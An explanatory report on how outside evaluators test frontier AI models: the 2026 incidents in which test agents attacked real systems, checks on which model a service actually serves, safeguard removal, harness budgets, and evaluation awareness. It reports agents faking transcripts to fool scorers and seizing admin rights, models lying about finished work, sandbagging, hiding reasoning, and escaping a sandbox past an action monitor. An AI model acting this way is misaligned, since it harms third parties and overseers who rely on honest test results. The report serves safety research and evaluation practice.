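| Tests | When the models acted | What revealed it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of seven models | 25 to 28 July | Security monitoring of network traffic | 28 July |
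| Anthropic's tests, three incidents | From April | A review of stored transcripts | 24 July |
| Anthropic's tests, a fourth incident | January | A search for transcripts to give METR | August |

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network and stopped every run within about an hour. A review of the transcripts then showed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. General security monitoring detected the activity after it had happened, because nobody had built monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran.

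Anthropic's tests were supposed to run without internet access. Irregular, a contractor, built the test environments, and the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company knowing. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in of its own. Anthropic acknowledged that watching the evaluation logs in real time, or reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, could have helped it find the problem sooner.

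A single recorded connection to an outside address would have disproved the claim that the environment was sealed. Without a check for such connections, Anthropic had to look for signs of internet access in what the models had written and read. Its first search covered 141,006 runs and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set while collecting material for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software had flagged for signs such as public web addresses. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Both searches supported claims about the transcripts they covered, but only the second covered enough for finding no others to be reassuring.

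The instructions given to a model also help outsiders judge whether it ignored its limits or never received any. AISI had not told its agents what they could and couldn't do with the internet. It released some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the laboratories for disclosing their incidents but objects that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. That is slightly too strong, because a victim has its own logs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face reported when it had cut them off, and METR found the same date in the agents' transcripts. But the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its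 first three incidents had not noticed anything.

These incidents give developers a better argument for watching outside tests. OpenAI learned from AISI on 3 August, six days after AISI's alarm, that its model had taken two of the 19 actions (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular had told it about a separate incident on 29 July. OpenAI promised to review how outside testers monitor tests, stop them and report incidents.

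The developer doesn't need to keep the test questions for any of this. The clue at AISI was unusual network traffic, which reveals little about what an evaluator asked. A developer could require live monitoring of outgoing connections and a deadline for reporting incidents, while the evaluator keeps the full transcripts and hands over the relevant ones if there is an incident. The EU code allows this, since evaluators can give permission for particular data.

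### The records METR had for the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking benchmark on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

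METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample can show how agents attacked, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many joined in, because it overrepresents those that did. After METR pointed out limitations in the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR could then report that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and that over 90% of them quickly joined the attack.

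Because METR had both records, it could also check one against the other. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one, and estimated that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The transcripts had gaps, partly because resets of the test machines had wiped stretches of activity, so METR estimated that they covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

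The agents had also tampered with the evidence. Some learned to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another, to fool the software that scored the benchmark. METR found this in about 7% of transcripts. The cases it found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not exclude subtler ones. Agents could also have altered the board, because they had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it by 19 July, and OpenAI made its copy on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the messages in any important way. Developers can reduce this doubt by sending environment logs, as they are written, to a machine the tested model cannot reach.

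OpenAI's control over queries also affected the investigation. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, and OpenAI's filters against hacking obstructed the work until the company switched them off. OpenAI also raised the rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, this would cut the time needed to read them all once from about 2 hours 40 minutes to 16 minutes. Using GPT-5.6 Sol was still awkward because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR caught the model making mistakes in its reading, including one that left out a large amount of data, and could not rule out that it had lied.

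OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, although agents kept compromising its systems after that. METR could not query the model that made up about 95% of the attackers because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR had argued before the investigation that investigators in such cases should also examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They cannot determine that from logs of what an agent did, and METR left the question out of scope.

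Anthropic's follow-up shows what an investigator can learn by also querying the model. In July, the company reported that its newest model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and took this as one reason for cautious optimism. Its researchers later restarted the model from points in the transcript to see what else it might have done. Anthropic said the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

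## Knowing which version of the model was tested

Complete logs show what a model did in a test, but not whether customers are using the same model. Developers and hosting companies can change almost everything about a product without changing its name.

### What can change behind a product name

Versions of a model that share a name may have different weights. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than the one the institute first tested. The newer checkpoint completed an attack on "Cooling Tower", a simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had done so. A statement that Mythos Preview had never completed the attack would have been true only of the earlier checkpoint.

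Hosting companies may serve a quantised copy of a model, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. The effect on performance varies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that quantisation cut the small model Llama 3 8B's score on a set of mathematics problems from about 20% to 15%. The much larger Llama 3 70B scored about 36% with or without it.

Servers can also fail or send requests to the wrong place. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

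A new system prompt can change a model's answers even when the weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents that year in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other. Filters, tools and harnesses vary too. Developers have also sometimes entered versions on public leaderboards that differed from the ones they released.

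### What an evaluator has to fix

A configuration is everything that determines how the tested system answers.

| Part of the configuration | What to record | Who can usually confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact version or checkpoint, numerical precision | Developer or host |
| Serving | Provider, dates, maximum input length, routing to other models | Mostly the developer or host |
| Instructions | System prompt, prompt templates | Evaluator, except for hidden prompts |
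| Settings | Randomness, reasoning effort | Evaluator, where the interface allows a choice |
| Harness and budget | Tools, memory, retries, limits on tokens and attempts | Evaluator |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on, whether the model had refusal training | Developer |

A test result comes from one configuration of a model. To apply it to a named product, the evaluator has to show that the product has the same configuration or explain why the differences don't affect the claim. If the developer adds a filter between the test and the launch, for example, that undermines a claim about how often customers get harmful answers, but not a claim about what a thief could do with the weights.

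*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider, the exact revision of their test code and all settings. It also recommends running a few questions first and comparing the scores with published ones, since a compressed copy of the model or a faulty template can reduce performance without evaluators noticing.

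### Testing whether an interface serves the advertised model

An evaluator can't reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. Cai and colleagues tried to make three other models claim to be Meta's Llama by adding one line to the system prompt, with mixed success. When they asked models about their own size or compression, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because busy servers process requests in batches, which can change an answer even with randomness set to zero. On 100 questions, Cai and colleagues never got an exact match between answers from a commercial interface and answers from their own copy of the same model.

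Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared distributions of answers. They sent the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the commercial interface, collecting several answers to each prompt from both. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is then

(average similarity within the trusted answers) + (average similarity within the interface's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

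Suppose two trusted answers match in 12 positions on average, as do two interface answers, but a trusted answer and an interface answer match in only 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sources ran the same model, all three averages would be about 12 and the statistic would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the evaluator shuffles the answers into two random groups, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the test flags the interface.

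With 25 prompts and an average of ten 50-token answers to each from both sources, the test detected compressed and watermarked versions of models 77.4% of the time (the median across versions). It was much worse at detecting when a host had halved the precision of the weights from 32 bits to 16.

Gao and colleagues then tested four Llama models that nine companies were selling access to in the summer of 2024. Counting each company's version of a model as one endpoint, they tested 31 endpoints and flagged 11, at a cost of under $1 per audit. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The test shows that the answers differ, but not why or whether they are worse.

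Nobody outside the developer has a trusted copy of a closed model, but evaluators can use answers from the developer's own interface as a reference. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this comparison to test "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers. Of the 24 endpoints they examined at three services, 11 looked like a different model from the one advertised, judging by their style of answering. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

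A model could pass this identity check and still behave differently from the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but it scored about 37% on medical exam questions through them and 84% through Google's interface. Under one attack on its safeguards, its answers scored about 0.67 for harmfulness through the resellers and 0.90 through Google, so a researcher using a reseller would have underestimated the risk of the real product.

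Zhang and colleagues also measured the error rates of Gao's test on endpoints they set up themselves. The test wrongly flagged 4.67% of the endpoints that served the stated model and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

Anyone who tests a model before release can use these methods to check, with little effort, whether the configuration has changed since the test. The evaluator can save a few hundred answers to harmless prompts, then send the same prompts to the product after launch. A clear difference would show a change, though it might only be a new system prompt. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because two versions can answer harmless prompts alike and dangerous ones differently.

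A dishonest host could evade the test by cheating only some of the time. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, using a compressed copy for 20% of answers cut the detection rate to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Zhu, Ye and colleagues made evasion harder in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) by using ordinary-looking prompts and asking each only once. They rank each answer among many from a trusted copy, based on how predictable its wording is to that copy. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from bottom to top. The method detected more substitutions than Gao's with the same number of queries, but it needs the model's weights, so it works only for open models.

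Other recent work has made constant monitoring affordable. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team sends the single letter "x" every hour and tracks the probabilities of the reply's possible first tokens. At GPT-4.1 prices, this costs 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao's test. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, mostly at hosting companies. They found one at xAI and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When asked about earlier suspected changes, the hosts Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

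The 2026 method from Chauvin and Lalanne's team uses prompts for which two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied, so that even a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie. It doesn't need access to token probabilities. It detected changes in eight of 53 endpoints within 23 days. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

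This evidence suggests that evaluators should worry more about resellers and hosts than about developers secretly swapping models on their own interfaces. But the monitoring that found no evidence of swapping by OpenAI covered only models that return token probabilities, and only through the programming interface, not ChatGPT. Cai and colleagues think the most promising way to prove which model is running is to use hardware that can certify which weights it has loaded. This reduced output by less than 3% in their test with 64 simultaneous requests, but the host has to agree to use it.

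### When to remove the safeguards

Suppose a chatbot on sale refuses 95 of 100 dangerous questions and answers the other five, four of them correctly.

If the questions are a random sample from a larger set, this result implies, with 95% confidence, that the chatbot would answer between 1.6% and 11.3% of that set. The four correct answers also show that the safeguards don't stop every such question. Both conclusions are about the product, so the evaluator has to test the product. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to reach the system the way its users do and to reproduce its filters, tools and memory.

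The result provides almost no evidence about the model's knowledge. Without safeguards, the model might correctly answer all 95 questions it refused, or none of them, so it could score anywhere from 4% to 99%. Scoring software that counts refusals as wrong answers would report 4%, the bottom of that range.

The evaluator also can't infer from the five answers that the model could correctly answer about 80% of questions on the material. The five aren't a random sample, because the safeguards let through only questions that looked harmless, and those may be easier than the rest. Even if the sample were random, the 95% interval would run from 28% to over 99%.

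To learn whether the model has the knowledge, the evaluator needs to ask a version with reduced safeguards the same questions. If that version gets 90 right, the model has the knowledge and only the safeguards keep it from customers. If it still gets only four right, that is evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, though the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the evaluator tried to get correct answers. OpenAI lowers safeguards for this reason in some hacking tests run by outside evaluators, and warns that the results don't show how its public products ordinarily behave.

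A version with reduced safeguards is a different configuration from the model on sale. Switching off an external filter doesn't change the model's weights, but removing refusal training does, and this may make the model better or worse at other tasks. Evaluators can check for this by giving both versions harmless questions of similar difficulty. If the scores differ, the reduced-safeguard version is a poor guide to the commercial model's knowledge.

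To support a claim that customers can't get dangerous help from a product, an evaluator may need to test both the deployed version and the version with reduced safeguards. If the reduced-safeguard version can't provide the help even under a strong test, the safeguards hardly matter. If it can, the claim depends entirely on the safeguards, and the evaluator has to test them by attacking the deployed system. For a claim about weights that anyone can download or steal, only the reduced-safeguard version is relevant, because whoever has the weights can leave out the filters and train the model not to refuse.

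### How the harness and budget change the score

A model may not show everything it can do even after its refusals are removed. The UK institute's gain of up to 59% from a tenfold token budget is one of several similar results. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The harness helped by condensing earlier work, as it did in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5.

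Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. As an illustration, the institute describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. At that pace, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt, so finding a ceiling can become very expensive. The evidence covers only hacking tasks, and results from METR suggest the pattern may not hold for all programming tasks.

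A low success rate can still matter if attempts are cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost the institute about $10 on average. If a model succeeded in one run out of twenty, each success would cost about $200, which many attackers could afford.

A score measures what the model achieved with one harness and one budget. The score is a lower bound on the model's capability, which is the best it could achieve with any harness and budget a user might have. For example, under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the institute's six longest hacking tasks. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt.

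A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are genuine. Cheating, leaked answers, or tuning the harness on the test questions can push the score above the model's real ability. The International Network's guidance recommends using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and reporting results only on the rest.

To compare two models, an evaluator has to test them under the same conditions, because lower bounds on what each can do don't establish which is better. If an evaluator shows that model A can do at least 40% of a set of tasks and model B at least 30%, B may still be the stronger model. The UK institute keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens for this reason, while acknowledging that the limit understates what the models can do.

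### Matching the harness to the claim

OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 pairs three kinds of claim with three choices of harness. The last column adds what each choice leaves unsettled.

| Claim | Harness | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do a type of task | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | Whether a better setup would achieve more |
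| System A outperforms system B | A shared harness, or a standard set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | What each could do in a harness built for it |
| The safeguards withstand an attack | A setup designed for the strongest credible attack by a stated kind of adversary | Whether they withstand better-equipped attackers |

The guidance does not cover claims about how a model tends to behave, because a harness that supports longer work may also change the unintended behaviour an evaluator is looking for.

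A developer's recommended harness is most useful for claims about capability. The developer knows which features its model relies on, and trying an extra harness can raise but not lower the best genuine result an evaluator finds. But if evaluators use only that harness, a company with an interest in the result has decided how thoroughly they test for capabilities.

A shared harness can favour its maker's models. OpenAI suggests Codex as a shared harness for coding agents, but it also makes some of the models that evaluators would compare. Its guidance mentions a benchmark, CORE-Bench, on which switching to Anthropic's Claude Code changed scores and costs. It would be fairer to run every model in each developer's harness and in an independent one. If the same model wins in every harness, the choice of harness is unlikely to explain the result. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should name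 the harness in the claim.

Testing safeguards with a standard harness shows what ordinary users can get past, but skilled attackers may get further. The UK institute's testers built a harness against GPT-5.5 that inserted the same bypass into each turn of a conversation, so the attack kept working through long tasks. Conversely, OpenAI points out that a test with a far larger budget than any realistic attacker's can make the safeguards look weaker than they are in practice.

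## Access to the model's reasoning when it may know it is being tested

An evaluator can test the exact configuration customers use, with a good harness and a generous budget, and still get a misleading result because the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. It matters most for claims about deception and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), since a model inclined to either has a reason to hide it from evaluators. Much of the evidence about awareness comes from models' written reasoning, so an evaluator's claims depend on how much of it the developer shares.

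### From final answers to editable reasoning

| What the evaluator gets | Deception | Sandbagging | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | False statements, if the evaluator knows the truth | A lower score when the prompt gives the model a reason to do badly | Only what the model mentions in its answer |
| Summarised reasoning | Stated intentions, if the summary keeps them | Stated plans to underperform, if the summary keeps them | Mentions that the summary keeps |
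| Raw reasoning traces | Stated intentions, which help to tell a lie from a mistake | Stated plans to underperform | Every written mention, but no unwritten awareness |
| Traces the evaluator can edit | Whether a particular thought makes deception more likely | Whether a particular thought lowers the score | Whether written awareness changes behaviour |

Final answers are sometimes enough to show that a model said something false. Apollo Research, which specialises in AI deception, gives models an impossible programming task, so any report of success is false. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card says that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. To call this lying rather than a mistake, an evaluator needs some evidence of intent, and the reasoning trace is the most direct source.

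Summaries of a model's reasoning are much less useful than raw traces, because a summary may drop the one sentence in which the model mentions being in a test, and the evaluator can't tell that it's missing. A summary can therefore support the claim that a model was aware of the test, but not the claim that it was unaware. Raw traces also help automated monitors. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a weak monitor caught more misbehaviour when it could read the trace. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo use traces in evaluations since GPT-5.

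### Editing o3's reasoning

If a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be being tested and then behaves well, the trace can't show that it behaved well for that reason, since the scenarios that look most artificial may also give it the least reason to misbehave. Apollo and OpenAI addressed this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measuring how often it then took covert actions, such as concealing important information from users or developers.

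Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) concludes that o3 behaved significantly worse when it did not speculate about being in an evaluation. Removing such reasoning raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two comparisons have different baselines, so their results can't be added together, but in both, the rate was lower when the reasoning was present.

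Query access would not have been enough for this, because the evaluators had to edit what the model had already written in its trace and let it continue from there. Someone with query access could type "this is a test" into the prompt, but the model may treat a user's statement differently from its own conclusion. Removing the thought of being tested by prompting is harder, because an instruction not to think about tests brings up the subject.

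If o3 rarely thinks about tests in ordinary use, an evaluator who reported 13.2% as its rate outside tests would probably have understated that rate by nearly half. The real-world rate may still differ from 24.2%, because evaluators design these scenarios to tempt the model, and o3 may have recognised some of them even after the edit without writing it down.

### GPT-5.5 answered correctly, but often suspected a test

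Apollo also tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, or sandbag. It gave the model questions in a context suggesting that a high score might lead the developer to remove its capabilities or block its release. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5, had underperformed in tests to avoid losing capabilities.

GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in two of the tests and scored 99.6% in a third, where it had an incentive to score below 50%. But in 52% of the samples with that incentive, its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its developer intends), compared with 0% of control samples without the incentive. In some samples, it referred to the exercise as a "sandbagging/deception eval".

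GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it has no inclination to sandbag, or because it noticed a sandbagging test and answered in order to pass. OpenAI says the model's awareness of being tested complicates the result but gives readers more information. That is true, since the final answers alone would have shown them only a near-perfect score.

According to the published numbers, only 0.4% of the answers were wrong. Even if all the wrong answers came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model would have answered more than 99% of that group correctly, assuming each sample counts equally. So awareness that the model wrote down can't explain most of the good result, though awareness it didn't write down still could.

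### Awareness that never reaches the trace

Anthropic has tried to measure this unwritten awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos Preview. It ran automated audits, in which software plays out risky situations with the model, and removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. It then examined both the model's text and its internal activity. In the system card, Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and none in 83.0%.

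According to Apollo Research, the model stated its awareness of being tested in 0.8% of turns, and Anthropic detected that awareness only internally in another 6.5%. An evaluator reading the traces would have found roughly one in nine of the aware turns. As a control, Anthropic looked at about 2,700 turns from its staff's real programming sessions. Seven of them (about 0.3%) showed internal signs of awareness, and the model stated it in none.

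The internal figures are estimates. Anthropic's main method produces written descriptions of the model's activations, and Anthropic warns that these descriptions can contain invented details. The results of a second method agreed only weakly with those of the first.

The rate also depends on whether evaluators count conversations or individual turns. Anthropic found no unstated awareness in 71.3% of conversations, so more than a quarter contained some, even though few individual turns did. Rates for different models are therefore hard to compare unless the tests and units match. The trade news site Forkast reports that Apollo found stated awareness in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. But the GPT-5.5 system card gives 22.1% for the checkpoint Apollo tested at the time, and the fall from that baseline is much smaller.

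### The UK institute's results for Mythos 5.2

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published some of the highest figures so far. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's study. This figure counts episodes in which the model raised the possibility, whether or not it concluded that it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

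*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also found that traces are becoming a less complete record of models' reasoning. The institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. Suspecting a test is surely easier than solving such problems, so a capable model may not need to write anything down to suspect one.

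Newer models were also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute observed this behavior only under explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

Monitoring a model's actions alone is not a reliable substitute for also seeing its reasoning. The institute asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox (a restricted computing environment) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all the model's episodes. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

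### How much good behaviour in a test still proves

Models often recognise tests, which is the basis of the argument for discounting good behaviour. If recognising a test makes a bad model behave well, good and bad models will both pass, and an evaluator who can't correct for this learns little from a pass.

How far a pass should lower a reader's estimate that a model is deceptive depends on how often the model recognises the test and how often that changes its behaviour. In the earlier example of a hidden ability, a clean result from a test that catches nine cases in ten lowered the estimate from 50% to 9%. A deception test that is equally good at catching models that take the situation to be real would do the same if the model never recognised it. If a deceptive model recognised the test 96% of the time and always behaved well when it did, a pass would lower the estimate only to 49%. If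 recognition changed its behaviour only half the time, the estimate would fall to about 35%.

#### Do models tell tests from real use?

Models can often tell when they are being tested. In one of its earlier studies, UK AISI improved its test software until models could not reliably distinguish real sessions from ordinary tasks run in that software. When asked, the models could still reliably identify alignment tests, because the tasks themselves were recognizable as tests. Anthropic's 0.3% figure for real programming sessions also suggests that Mythos Preview did not simply suspect that everything was a test.

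However, those sessions were mostly routine, and Anthropic cautions that a model may wrongly suspect a test more often in real situations with higher stakes. If so, good behaviour in tests would be more informative than it looks, because a model that suspects a test in every dangerous situation should also behave well in the real ones.

#### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

A model could notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would, and Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude. The o3 experiment shows that recognising a test did change one model's behaviour. The evidence for Mythos Preview is more mixed. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness of being tested in an early version, the model cooperated more often with people trying to misuse it. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited,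 and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Suppressing random signals as a control had smaller or no significant effects.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap because readers need the direction and size of the effect to work out how far to discount the audit.

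A similar dispute followed the UK institute's July incident, in which models attacked real targets during a hacking test. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that improvement alone doesn't show whether they were better trained or more aware of being evaluated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is correct.

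#### Does it always make behaviour look better?

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated replications of the July incident, Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated, gave invalid reasons, and attacked. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

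A model that believes the people in a test aren't real may therefore behave worse than it otherwise would. Evaluators still have reason to take the bad behaviour seriously, because the model can also mistake real people for simulated ones, as it did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. So a model's awareness of being tested is a stronger reason to doubt good results than to dismiss bad behaviour.

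After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It had specific grounds for this, including attempts by models to get another copy to conceal evidence. But a test can't reassure anyone if good results are worrying too. Evaluators who share METR's concern should say in advance what further evidence would make a good result reassuring.

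#### Can the evaluator correct for it?

Raw traces allow a partial correction. If the model was unaware of the test in four of 100 independent episodes, an evaluator who could identify those four could examine them separately, and in the example above they would almost certainly expose a deceptive model. But a trace shows only whether the model wrote about a test, and Mythos Preview usually wrote nothing about it when it was aware.

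A small independent study, *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, supports this doubt. Across 32,170 runs, test-like features of the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than statements of test awareness in the reasoning trace. Refusal rates were 7.5 to 13 percentage points higher on prompts labelled as tests than on prompts resembling ordinary use, though some of that difference may be because the test prompts made more obviously harmful requests.

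Even a full reasoning trace can be hard to interpret. OpenAI describes a model that, late in training, reasoned so elaborately about how others might judge it that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation.

A reasoning trace that mentions a possible test is therefore good evidence that the model suspected one, but a trace that doesn't mention one is poor evidence that it didn't. That evidence is even weaker if the developer has trained the model to keep its traces looking good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) warns that the usefulness of traces may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, but an evaluator can't establish this from the traces alone.

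Evaluators can measure the effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested more directly by editing its reasoning trace or suppressing its internal signals of that awareness. They can then report the rate of bad behaviour with and without awareness, as Apollo Research did for o3. Apollo argues that outside evaluators should get whatever access a developer's own team used for such tests, unless the developer can show that an alternative works equally well.

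### Assessments limited by awareness

Apollo once withheld a verdict for this reason. Anthropic gave it an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and published the system card in February. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the card cites evaluation awareness as a reason Apollo could not properly assess the model's alignment.

Anthropic's measure showed that Opus 4.6 was less likely than its predecessor to say it was being tested. But the model's system card, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, adds that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. An evaluator relying only on what the model said would have thought it easier to test than its predecessor.

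*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical commentary on the card, argues that Anthropic treated Apollo's lack of meaningful results as a minor procedural detail when it should have been a serious warning. The criticism is fair about prominence, because a reader skimming a list of outside testers could easily mistake Apollo's name for an endorsement. Apollo was right to withhold a conclusion that its evidence couldn't support.

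It did reach conclusions about later models, reporting no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm from scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) than the models it used for comparison. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reaches a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. Both claims are comparative, so they could mislead if the newer model was better at recognising the tests.

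Other evaluators publish their results with a warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. UK AISI urged caution about its tests of whether models would continue sabotage already under way, citing evaluation awareness and limited coverage. In these tests, Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The warning applies more strongly to the Opus 4.7 result.

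## Access to weights, activations and fine-tuning

Anthropic needed weight-level access to measure a model's awareness of being tested when that awareness never appeared in its text. Evaluators also need this access for many tests of abilities that training has suppressed. In experiments on models with known secrets, fine-tuning has clearly improved evaluators' results, but examining the models' internals has sometimes added little.

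### What evaluators do with activations

Each layer of a language model produces several thousand activations for every token of a text, and these can contain information that the answer leaves out. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one piece of that information, such as whether the model is being deceptive. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built deception probes in four steps:

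1. They told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, followed this with a true or false statement, and recorded the activations at one layer.
2. They found the weighted sum of those activations that best separated the honest cases from the dishonest ones.
3. They calculated the same sum for each token of the model's test answers and averaged it over each answer.
4. They compared these averages with the model's scores on ordinary chat, because a raw score means little by itself.

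A token's score is w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, and w and b are the weights and constant set by training. A high score means the activations resemble those recorded when the model was pretending to be dishonest, but it doesn't show that the activations affected the answer.

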